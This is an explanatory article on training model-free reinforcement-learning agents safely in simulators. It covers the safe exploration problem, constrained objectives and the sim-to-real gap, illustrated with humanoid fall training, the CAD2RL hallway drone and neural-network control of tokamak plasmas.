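# Training Model-Free Agents for Safety in Simulators

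## Why agents are trained for safety in simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Engineers use it to make robots walk, fly drones, steer the plasma inside experimental fusion devices and drive cars. Some errors in these tasks wreck a machine or injure a person, so most of the trials take place in a simulator, a program that computes, step by step, how the machine and its surroundings would respond to each action. Once the agent performs well there, engineers copy it onto the real machine. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test problems for safe learning, describes training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical of the field. Bao, Peng and Zhou's *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the practice as nearly universal among researchers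 who build walking robots.

### A robot that learns not to fall

A humanoid robot learning to stay on its feet is one example of the method. The robot's state at any moment consists of the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body, and the rate at which it is turning. In Meng, Liu and colleagues' *SafeFall* (2025), which uses the commercial Unitree G1 humanoid, an action is a set of target positions for 29 joints, and the agent issues a new set 50 times a second. The motors move the robot into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers define, such as 1 for every step the robot stays upright and 0 once it is on the floor. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions. Training adjusts that network to increase the total reward.

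Many agents also learn a value for each state, which is the total reward to expect from that state onward. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones. If each counts for 0.99 of the one before it, a robot that never falls has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and a robot with five upright steps left has a value of about 4.9. The agent does not calculate these figures from physics. It starts with guesses, and after every step it shifts its guess for the state it has just left:

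V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the robot left, r the reward it received, s′ the state it arrived in, γ the discount of 0.99, and α a small number that sets how much each experience changes the guess.

A model-free agent learns a policy, or the value of actions, directly from experience, without learning to predict what its actions will cause. Hester and Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, contrast this with model-based learning, in which the agent learns from experience how its surroundings respond and then calculates values by planning with that learned model. OpenAI's teaching text *Kinds of RL Algorithms* treats this choice as one of the most important distinctions among reinforcement learning methods. A world model is anything that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action, whether engineers wrote it by hand or a network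 learned it from data, so a physics simulator is a world model.

### The safe exploration problem

A robot may lean so far forward that its next step always ends in a fall. The true value of that state is 0, but a network trained mostly on upright robots might estimate it at 100. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each fall lowers the estimate by a tenth, first to 90 and then to 81, so it takes 29 falls to get below 5. Nothing corrects the estimate before the first fall. A neural network can need fewer falls than this, because what it learns about one lean carries over to similar leans, and it can also learn from records of another robot's falls. Some robot must still have fallen, though. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or a similar one, and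 learned from the result.

An agent explores by taking actions that do not look best on present evidence in order to learn more, and some of those actions do irreversible harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter. Common exploration methods pick actions at random or treat untried ones as promising, and either method can crash the helicopter. Engineers can add a rule that overrides the agent and makes the helicopter climb when it is too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted such rules where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

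Training humanoids directly on hardware is slow and risks damaging them. Full-sized humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kg, and Meng and colleagues warn that one uncontrolled fall can leave the robot inoperable. Learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which Bao and colleagues equate to months of continuous running on hardware, with people standing by throughout. Laboratories usually protect the robot by hanging it from a gantry, but Hu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) that the gantry restricts the robot's movement and drags it about. They replaced the gantry with a robot arm that supports the humanoid on elastic ropes, senses the forces and lifts it back up after a failure. Twenty minutes of real training under the arm doubled the humanoid's walking speed. So learning on hardware is possible, though this humanoid was 56 cm tall, weighed 3.4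 kg and had already learned to walk in a simulator.

Penalizing an agent heavily for each accident does not eliminate accidents. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came near the bottom of the screen. A human overseer first blocked every such move by one agent, which then faced only a penalty larger than anything it could win in a game. The agent mostly stayed out of the zone but kept returning at a low, steady rate because of forgetting. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as learning continued. The attempts stopped when the experimenters switched learning off and had the agent always take its top-ranked action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic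 Fear*, found the same relapses even on toy problems. Both results favour finishing the learning where accidents do no harm, then deploying a policy that no longer changes.

A person can guard the agent instead, but this takes time. In Pong, a person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked its catastrophic moves, and a classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions. The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, which has more varied ways to die, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but did not reach zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

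They also suggested that model-based agents might not have to experience a disaster before learning to avoid it, since a good world model learned in safe regions could predict a disaster the agent has never met. Researchers are still working on how to do this safely outside a simulator. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a learned model, describes safety during training as a central challenge, because an agent that is uncertain how the world responds is exploring with every action.

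### What a simulator supplies

Crashes in a simulator don't damage real robots, and SafeFall relies heavily on this. Its policy takes over once a fall is unavoidable and moves the body to limit damage, so Meng and colleagues needed falls to train it on. They produced 81,920 trajectories by shoving a simulated robot, making its foot slip, corrupting its sensor readings or delaying its commands by up to 200 milliseconds.

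A simulator can also start the robot in any state. Early in training, the team placed the robot in random poses and orientations just above the ground, which avoided simulating the walk before each fall. No laboratory can reset a real robot this way, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists such resets among the differences between simulated and real experience.

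Measurement is also easier in a simulator, where a physics engine computes the force on every part of the robot at every step. Meng and colleagues built the reward from these forces, with a weight of 1,000 on blows to the head and hands and 0.5 on blows to the torso. The trained policy runs on the real G1 with only joint and tilt sensors and no reading of impact forces.

Finally, simulators on graphics processors now simulate thousands of robots in parallel, which can cut training time to minutes, as in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025).

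In simulated tests, SafeFall cut the peak contact force by 68.3 percent compared with a robot that kept running its walking controller. On the physical G1, it cut the peak impulse over a tenth of a second by 22.1 percent compared with a robot whose joints only damped the motion. SafeFall therefore helped on hardware too, but the two figures can't be used to work out how much of the benefit carried over, because they measure different quantities against different baselines. Meng and colleagues add that the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs and ledges, where falls often do the worst damage.

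Nine years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had made the general argument that the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe in the real world. They added that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, since simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. They therefore proposed that an agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore conservatively in the real world.

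Later work supports this caveat. Hu and colleagues trained a small humanoid to swing itself up on ropes using the real robot from scratch, because the motion of the cables is hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues considered people harder to simulate, and noted that tasks involving people are also the ones where safety matters most. *Safety-Gymnasium* predicts that such difficulties will push training back into the real world. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out a further problem, which is that an agent that keeps exploring after it leaves the simulator will keep performing non-optimal acts, some of which would be catastrophic.

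### A budget for harm

In the example so far, the robot avoids falling only because falling loses reward. That folds safety into the task, and a designer who wants a robot both fast and safe has to guess how many points a fall should cost. If the guess is too low, the agent will accept falls for the sake of speed. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward, the designers define a cost, a number charged for unsafe events such as a collision, and they set a budget for it. In the notation of As, Qu and colleagues' *SPiDR* (2025), the problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

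maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, both with later amounts discounted, and d is the budget.

The constraint applies to the expected cost, so it limits the average but does not rule out any single event. For example, if each fall ends the run and costs 1, and the budget is 0.01, then (ignoring the discount) a policy that falls once in every hundred runs is within the budget.

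A safety constraint on the trained policy doesn't necessarily limit harm during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several algorithms in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints. Two standard methods designed to stay within a cost budget learned the tasks but violated the constraint repeatedly, especially early in training, and were still violating it after their performance had settled. For this reason, some researchers measure harm during training separately. Achiam and Amodei proposed measuring the average cost over all of training, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) adds a measure of how long runs of consecutive unsafe steps last.

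### From the simulator to the world

The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences between a simulator and reality that make a policy behave differently in the two. For example, a real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than the simulator assumed; real motors respond late; and friction changes as surfaces wear. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish these differences in the environment from the resulting difference in performance, which they write as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A policy that tolerates errors in the physics can keep the performance difference small even when the simulator is crude. Training can also widen the performance difference, because an agent may learn to earn reward by exploiting a mistake in the simulated physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy onto hardware can endanger the robot and the people near it.

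Zero-shot transfer means deploying a simulator-trained policy in the real world with no further training there. This leaves no chance to correct for the simulator's errors before the policy acts.

Domain randomization is the most common way to prepare an agent for the move from simulator to reality. Engineers vary the simulator's physics or appearance during training so that the real world is like one more version of it. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from crude rendered images with random colours, lights and camera positions. On real webcam images it was accurate to about 1.5 cm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics. Their robot arm, trained only in simulation, pushed a real object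 to its target about as well as it had pushed the simulated one.

Randomization assumes that the simulator settings that match reality have some chance of coming up in training, which *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes as P(φ_real) > 0. Meng and colleagues, for instance, drew floor friction from between 0.3 and 1.0, which excludes a wet floor with a friction of 0.1. Randomization also covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary, as *Physical AI* (2026) observes, and even when the range is right, averaging over it can understate the real cost.

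### Safe training and a safe policy

Saying that an agent was "trained safely in a simulator" can mean that its training harmed nobody or that the finished policy is safe to use. Any simulator makes the training harmless, however poor its physics, because it contains nothing to hurt. It ensures that the policy is safe only as far as it resembles reality in the respects that matter to the policy. In CMDP terms, verifying that C_sim(π) ≤ d does not establish that C_real(π) ≤ d. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, add that a policy that breaks its constraint after transfer to the real world is most dangerous where safety must hold on first contact.

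Moving a model-free agent from its simulator to deployment also takes away its access to a world model. During training, the simulator computes the consequence of every action the agent tries. After deployment, the agent keeps the responses it learned but cannot work out what an untried action would do. Other agents keep a world model after deployment, and some use it to check an action before taking it. If the simulator was accurate and training covered the dangers, the policy may already reflect everything the agent could have learned about them from the simulator. Where the world differs from the simulator, however, a policy without a world model has no prediction to compare with what is happening. Does an agent lose protection when it leaves its simulator, and if so, in which situations?

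## A drone that learned to avoid walls from rendered hallways

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a neural network to fly a small drone through office corridors using only computer-generated images of hallways. The network then flew real drones in two university buildings with no further training. This is an early example of zero-shot transfer in a task purely about safety, because the network learned only to avoid collisions.

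At the time, drones that flew indoors usually built a three-dimensional map from laser scanners, depth cameras or stereo cameras and planned a path through it. Most drones that learned to fly did so by imitating human pilots, so their training data was limited to what people could record. Sadeghi and Levine wanted a drone that carried one ordinary camera and learned by trial and error. A quadrotor is too fragile for many collisions and has a short battery life, so they ran the trials in a simulator.

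### Choosing a direction from one picture

The network receives one colour image, with no measurement of distance. It divides the image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells, and each cell stands for flying towards that part of the image at a fixed speed. Choosing a cell near the top makes the drone climb, and choosing one near the left edge makes it turn left. The network scores each of the 1,681 cells, and the drone flies towards the highest-scoring one.

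The network first learned a simpler task, predicting from the image alone whether anything lay within one metre in the direction of each cell. The simulator computed the correct answers by drawing a one-metre line from the camera in each direction and checking whether it hit an obstacle. A drone can fly using this network alone by heading for the cell most likely to be clear, and Sadeghi and Levine used that version as a baseline.

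One clear metre is a poor guide to a safe route, however. It may lead into a dead end, and a drone can often steer around an obstacle that is less than a metre away. The second stage of training therefore measured what happened after each choice:

1. The simulator placed the drone at a random position and heading and rendered the image from its camera.
2. From that state, it flew 1,681 separate flights, one starting in each direction. After the first move, the current policy steered.
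3. It added up the rewards that each flight earned over a short horizon of five steps.
4. The network learned to predict all 1,681 totals from the image, which improved the policy for the next round.

The total for a first direction a_t, chosen on seeing image I_t, is called its return:

Q(I_t, a_t) = Σ γ^(s−t) R(I_s, a_s), summed from s = t to s = t + 5

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. The reward R is 0 at a collision, which ends the flight. Otherwise it is min(1, (d − r) / (τ − r)), where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the drone's radius and τ is a threshold distance. With a radius of 0.2 m and a threshold of 0.6 m, a drone 0.4 m from a wall earns 0.5 for that step, and one at least 0.6 m away earns the full 1. A direction scores well if it keeps the drone away from obstacles for the whole flight.

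### Why the method needs a simulator

Under the update rule described earlier, an agent learns only about the action it took, so a real drone that flies left learns nothing about what would have happened if it had flown right. Sadeghi and Levine's simulator returned the drone to the same state after each flight, so they could try every direction from each image and record the outcome.

Nobody could try all 1,681 directions from the same state with a real drone. Even if a person could return it to the same spot in ten seconds, the trials would take more than four and a half hours, many flights would end in a wall, and the air would move between attempts. The reward also depends on the exact distance to the nearest obstacle at every step, which a simulator can compute but a single camera does not measure.

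The simulator in this method is a borrowed model, a world model that engineers use to train an agent but don't deploy with it. The agent was model-free because its network never learned to predict the next image or the drone's next position. All the information about consequences came from the simulator, and the drone flew using only the scores that the network had learned from it.

### Varied hallways and realistic ones

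Sadeghi and Levine built 24 hallways from 12 floor plans and used nine of the plans for training. They chose wall textures at random from a pool of 200, including wood, metal, carpet and stone, and placed and aimed the lights at random. They also varied the camera's height and angle and furnished some hallways with items from a set of 21, such as benches and chairs. The rendered hallways did not look realistic because the aim was variety. This was domain randomization of appearance, but they did not vary the physics of flight.

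They then tested which features of the simulator mattered, using four sets of training images of equal size. The first set showed three hallways and the second showed all nine, both with fixed textures and lights. The third showed the same nine hallways with randomized textures and lights. The fourth came from a scan of a real hallway in Cory Hall at the University of California, Berkeley, and had the hallway's true shape and photographic textures.

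Comparing the four networks in flight would have taken too many flights, and changes in air currents and lighting would have made the results less reliable. Instead, each network labelled the free space in 620 real photographs from Cory Hall and a second Berkeley building, Sutardja Dai Hall, and the labels were checked against depth camera data. The network trained on randomized hallways was the most accurate, well ahead of the one trained on the scan, even though the scan showed a corridor much like those in the photographs.

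The test is stronger evidence for randomization than against realism. The nine hallways with fixed textures had the same shapes as the randomized ones, so the difference in results between those two sets comes from the varied textures and lights. The scan was realistic, unlike the randomized set, but it also showed only one hallway. Labelling photographs is easier than flying, because a drone must act on its labels while it drifts.

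### Real flights

Sadeghi and Levine compared the fully trained network with the free-space baseline in real flights, using two models of the Parrot Bebop, a consumer drone. The baseline had also learned from randomized images, so the comparison shows what the simulated flights added beyond the one-metre test.

| Building | Controller | Distance flown | Collisions | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
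| Cory Hall | Free-space baseline | 162 m | 13 | 12.5 m |
| Cory Hall | CAD2RL | 164 m | 6 | 27.3 m |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | Free-space baseline | 53 m | 7 | 7.6 m |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | CAD2RL | 55 m | 4 | 13.7 m |

Overall, CAD2RL collided 10 times and the baseline 20 times over nearly the same distance. With so few collisions, CAD2RL would come out this far ahead by luck about one time in twenty even if the two controllers were equally good. Both did worse in Sutardja Dai Hall, which has narrower corridors, glossy blank walls and stronger air currents.

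CAD2RL still hit something about every two minutes in Cory Hall and about once a minute in the other building. It had done far better in the simulated scan of Cory Hall, where about 40 percent of its 60 flights covered the full 1.2 km without a collision, so its flights averaged at least 480 m. The scan had realistic walls, so appearance alone probably does not explain the difference. The simulated drone moved at a constant speed, while the real one drifted because of turbulence and imperfect stabilization.

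The policy handled some situations that were not in its training. It climbed a staircase until it reached the altitude limit the experimenters had set, and it avoided a chair they placed in its path. On another flight, it rose to pass through a window-like opening in a wall, then flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. None of the training hallways had a reflective door.

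Randomization could not have prevented this crash, because no setting of the simulator produced such a door. In the earlier notation, P(φ_real) = 0. Keeping the simulator on board would probably not have helped, since a model of the same hallways would have predicted open space where the door was. The drone could not learn from the crash because its training was over. Collisions in the simulator did no damage, but training there protected the deployed drone only from the kinds of obstacle the simulator contained and others that looked similar.

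Sadeghi and Levine suggested adding some real training data to improve the results. VentureBeat's *AI guides single camera drone through hallways it's never seen before* describes a later drone trained this way, with a large amount of simulated data and a small amount of real flying. The drone still hit a glass door in 30 percent of its trials in curved hallways.

### Drones trained in simulators since then

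Many later developers replaced the ordinary camera with a depth camera, which measures distance directly. The colour and texture of a wall matter much less to a depth camera, so the simulator can be cruder. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained a policy among plain boxes, spheres, cylinders and planes, and it flew a drone through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second. Their method is not model-free, because it uses the simulator's equations to compute how each change to the policy would change the outcome.

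Some simulator-trained drones now fly much more safely than CAD2RL did. The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), which also learned through a simulator's equations, used a depth camera and flew 589 m over 20 real flights without a collision. CAD2RL collided 10 times in 219 m, though its routes and sensors were different.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used model-free training in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. They flew their drone through 15-metre indoor courses ten times at each combination of speed and difficulty, rearranging the obstacles before each flight. Every flight succeeded in the two easier courses, and 90 and 80 percent succeeded in the two hardest, at 7 metres per second. A filter on the drone contributed to this reliability by changing commands that would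 bring it too close to an obstacle. In simulated tests at the same speed, adding the filter raised the success rate from 52 to 75 percent.

Drones that fly through unfamiliar places with one ordinary camera, as CAD2RL's did, are still less reliable. *GaussFly* (2026) took the opposite approach to CAD2RL and trained its policy in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real room. It reports success on 80 percent of real flights in that room and 65 percent in a room it had not reconstructed. In *Skytopia* (2026), a policy trained in simulation reached a place shown to it in a picture on 57 percent of real flights across an indoor space, an open outdoor site and woodland.

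The strongest result for a single camera comes from drone racing, where the course is known in advance. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat three human world champions in head-to-head races and reached 100 km/h. The course had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 m wide, and the rules allowed no outside positioning system.

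MonoRace divides the work that CAD2RL gave to a single network. Its first network finds the gates in the camera image, and was trained on seven synthetic images for every real one, with randomized colours, lighting and blur. Software then combines the gates' known positions with motion-sensor readings to estimate where the drone is. A second, very small network, the policy, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The policy learned entirely in a simulator with randomized physics.

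The team trained several versions of the policy, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version succeeded on 88.4 percent of 43 real flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development problems or hardware. The simulator predicted lap times closely but crash rates poorly. Every version finished about 90 percent of its simulated flights, but the simulator left out errors in the position estimate, and those errors caused some of the real crashes. So a simulator that accurately predicts a policy's performance may still be a poor guide to its safety. MonoRace also could not detect other drones, and it flew into another team's drone in a four-drone race.

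Some crashes had a different cause. Hard turns and vibration pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit, and the false readings corrupted the position estimate. Bahnam and colleagues fixed this by putting the training simulator's equations of motion on the drone. The software compares the measured acceleration with the one these equations predict, and uses the prediction when the two differ too much. Here the equations are a carried model, meaning a world model that the agent keeps after deployment. The policy that won the competition's time trial crashed on two of four flights without this correction and on none of three with it. Seven flights are too few to measure the benefit, but when the team reprocessed the recording of an earlier crash with the correction, the estimated path led into the gate that the drone had actually hit.

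## Controlling fusion plasma with a policy trained on a physics simulator

Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control the plasma in a working fusion device (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). They trained the network entirely in a physics simulator and ran it on the device with no further training. They knew the simulator was unreliable in certain states, so they designed the training to keep the plasma out of those states.

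### Holding a plasma with magnets

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which takes extreme heat. Fuel this hot is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into charged particles, and no solid container can hold it. A tokamak holds it with magnetic fields inside a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel.

Degrave and colleagues used TCV, a research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 m high. The policy set the voltages on 19 control coils 10,000 times a second to control the plasma's position, shape and electric current. A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but any small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the coils push the plasma back. In the tallest plasma of these experiments, such a movement would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds without correction, and the policy could make about seven decisions in that time.

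A plasma that escapes control can hit the wall and abruptly lose its current, an event called a disruption. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges disrupted on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, and that loss of vertical control caused 77 percent of those disruptions. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) says that even a few disruptions could permanently damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction.

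Training a policy on a real tokamak risks damaging the machine, although research tokamaks survive many disruptions. It would also produce little useful data, because an untrained policy sets voltages almost at random and would soon lose the plasma. Degrave and colleagues note that collecting useful data already requires a good policy. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

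### What the simulator computes and what it omits

The simulator, called FGE, treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits. From the coil voltages it computes the currents, and then it finds the plasma shape in which the magnetic force balances the pressure:

J × B = ∇p

Here J is the current density, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is the pressure gradient. The simulator takes five such steps for each decision the policy makes.

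FGE describes the plasma's interior with a few adjustable numbers rather than computing how heat and current spread through it. These include the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, how sharply the current peaks at the centre, and the plasma's electrical resistance. FGE also assumes that the plasma is the same all the way round the ring, so it cannot simulate instabilities that vary around it.

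Nobody can know these three values before a discharge, so the team randomized them in training, a method called domain randomization of the physics. At the start of each episode, they drew the values at random from ranges found in past experiments, then held them fixed. The agent couldn't see the values, so it had to learn a policy that worked for all of them. The simulator also delayed the sensor readings, added noise to them and shifted the voltages, to match TCV's equipment.

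### Two networks, one of them deployed

For each objective, such as the plasma current or the distance of the plasma's edge from its target, the designers converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. They combined the scores into a single reward that favours improving the worst score. The reward for perfect control is 100 points per second, or 0.01 per decision.

The policy network takes in measurements from 34 magnetic flux loops and 38 magnetic field probes, the currents in the coils, and the control targets for that moment. It must compute its output within 50 microseconds, so it has only 266,280 parameters and no memory of earlier readings. A second network, the critic, learns the value of each action and helps to train the policy. The critic never runs on the machine, so it can be larger, with 718,337 parameters and a memory.

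The critic's memory mattered more than its size. A single set of readings gives only partial information about the plasma, and a sequence gives more. Policies trained with a critic without memory were notably worse, even when the team enlarged that critic to 3.4 million parameters.

Neither the policy network nor the critic network predicts the plasma's next state, so the agent is model-free, and FGE is a separate physics simulator used to train it. During training, the critic estimates how well each action will turn out. Only the policy is deployed, so it runs without FGE or the critic's estimates.

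### Tests on TCV

In each test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 0.0872 seconds. In the first test, the policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and returned it to its starting condition. The team aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the shape within 2 cm. The later tests used shapes that were harder to control, each with its own policy.

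| Test | Typical error in current | Typical error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manoeuvres | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for ITER | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Plasma with its D shape reversed | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Every error was within the original aims. The team estimated the plasma's real shape from magnetic measurements, a method that typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm. The smallest shape errors are therefore smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

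The simulator, FGE, does not model pressure changes during a discharge, which is its main omission. When particle beams heated the plasma and raised its pressure, the policy still held the shape. Training at many fixed pressures was enough for it to handle a changing one. Each row of the table describes one discharge, so the results show what the policies could do but not how often they fail.

### Staying out of states that the simulator gets wrong

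In some states no setting of FGE resembled reality, so randomization could not help. Degrave and colleagues used rewards and early stops to train the policy to avoid these states, a method they call "learned-region avoidance".

One such state involved the coils' power supplies, which can stick and deliver no current for some time if the controller asks for too little voltage when a coil's current changes direction. The simulator modeled the supplies with only a delay and an offset, so its coils never stuck, and a policy trained there could have learned that a slow reversal was harmless. Because the sticking was hard to model, the team left the simulator unchanged and penalized currents near zero in the reward. The trained policy raised the voltage at each reversal, which took the current through zero quickly and avoided stuck coils on the real machine.

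The other tool was termination, which ends the simulated episode and gives the agent a large negative reward when a chosen condition occurs. The team used it for states that the simulator modeled poorly and for the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

With a reward of 0.01 per decision and a discount of 0.99, perfect control has a value of 1. If a stop carries a penalty of 5 points, the value is still 0.96 when the plasma is 500 decisions (50 milliseconds) from a stop, close to that of perfect control. It falls to −1.2 at 100 decisions and −4.4 at 10. The agent therefore learns to turn the plasma away from a stop during the last few tens of milliseconds, if the simulator is accurate enough there to show which actions do so.

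Termination also keeps inaccurate physics out of the training data, so the agent can't learn to exploit the simulator's errors in the states where episodes end. But the agent gets no practice at recovering from those states. If something pushes the real plasma into one, the network keeps setting voltages based on what it learned in other states. Meng and colleagues could train a humanoid to fall well because their simulator covered falls, but a policy trained with early termination doesn't learn an equivalent skill.

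The method depends on experts in three ways. First, somebody has to know that a fault exists, and the team discovered some only by watching its policies. Early policies drove unequal currents through two of TCV's main coils. This earned a high reward but put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team added a reward for keeping the two currents close.

The fault must also appear in something the simulator computes. FGE cannot produce an instability that varies around the ring, so no stop can trigger when one begins. Designers can only exclude the conditions in which such instabilities tend to occur, such as a low edge safety factor, a number that describes how the magnetic field winds around the plasma's edge.

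Finally, somebody has to choose the threshold for ending an episode. A wide margin forbids states that might be useful, while a narrow one lets the policy operate where the simulator is already becoming inaccurate. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for the opening phase of a discharge in a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. Ten hand-written conditions could end an episode, including the current straying more than 50 kA from its target, the plasma's edge straying more than 20 cm, and the edge safety factor falling below 2.

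Some of these conditions applied only in one phase. The plasma starts against the inner wall and must later detach from it, so touching that wall was allowed in the first phase but ended the episode in the second. An agent could also earn a fairly high reward by holding a small plasma against the wall and never trying to detach it. Adishchev and colleagues added a reward for reaching the second phase to discourage this. The trained controller detached the plasma in 86 percent of 1,024 simulated scenarios and kept it detached to the end in 58 percent. Most of the failures came at high currents, which the team suspects the machine could not reach in this way.

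Robotics researchers have since developed ways to avoid uncertain states automatically, but in both of these fusion projects people wrote the list of states to avoid, and there is no evidence that such a list is complete. Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown for any machine that cannot tolerate a disruption.

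### A training model learned from the machine's records

Seo and colleagues wanted to prevent tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break and reconnect. It is the leading cause of disruptions, and in the conditions planned for ITER it often ends the discharge before a controller can suppress it. Physicists can calculate when a plasma will tear, but the calculations are too large to run during an experiment. No fast physics simulator could serve as the training environment.

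The team instead used records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They used magnetic sensor data to label each moment as stable or tearing. They then trained a neural network to predict the plasma's pressure and "tearability" 25 milliseconds ahead from its present condition and the machine's settings. Tearability is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of tearing.

This network took the place of the simulator. The policy received measurements of five quantities, such as temperature and density, at 33 points from the centre of the plasma to its edge. It set the power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward was

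R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is the predicted pressure, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, a tearability of 0.49 earns 2.3 and a tearability of 0.51 earns −0.01. The policy therefore learned to raise the pressure only while the tearability stayed under the threshold.

Every training step began from a plasma state picked at random from the records, and the model predicted only 25 milliseconds ahead, so its errors could not build up over a long simulated discharge. The policy never trained far from conditions that DIII-D had reached.

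In a discharge with conventional control, the plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. Policies trained with k = 0.5 and k = 0.7 each kept a plasma stable for the planned duration. The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, failed because its training environment did not include the minimum beam power that the operators had set on the machine for other reasons. The policy kept cutting the power until it reached that minimum, and when an instability approached after 5.5 seconds, it tried to cut the power further and could not.

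All but one of the earlier discharges in the session had disrupted, compared with two after the policy came into use. Seo and colleagues attribute one of those two to an unrelated loss of control of the plasma current. But the earlier group includes discharges that tore before the policy had taken over, so the comparison overstates the policy's benefit. They also report that the estimated tearability stayed below the threshold in the k = 0.5 discharge. That estimate comes from the model used to train the policy, so the plasma's survival is stronger evidence.

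### Where each model's information about danger comes from

FGE simulates the dangers that follow from its equations. One is the vertical instability, which it simulates even for plasma shapes that nobody has made before, so Degrave and colleagues could train a policy to hold two plasmas at once. They considered improving their policies with TCV's past data but doubted that it was varied enough, and there is little or no data for new shapes. The policy could learn about dangers that FGE doesn't simulate, such as stuck coils, only through the rewards and termination conditions that the designers chose.

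The DIII-D model was learned from records of past plasmas, so it captures dangers that have already occurred in the machine. Nobody had to understand why a plasma tears or write down which states are bad, but the records had to include many plasmas that tore. Training in a physics simulator can prevent such accidents from the start, while a model learned from records can only help prevent more of them. Collecting such records on ITER would be very expensive. The model's predictions also come without explanations, and they are reliable only near the training data. Seo and colleagues checked that their experiments fell within the range of that data.

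*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a model built from simple physics and learned components. The model covers the ramp-down, the risky phase in which operators reduce the current to end a discharge. The data came from 311 ramp-downs, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor. The researchers trained an agent across the model's uncertainties and used it to plan the ramp-down in advance rather than to control the plasma directly.

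### Plasma controllers since 2022

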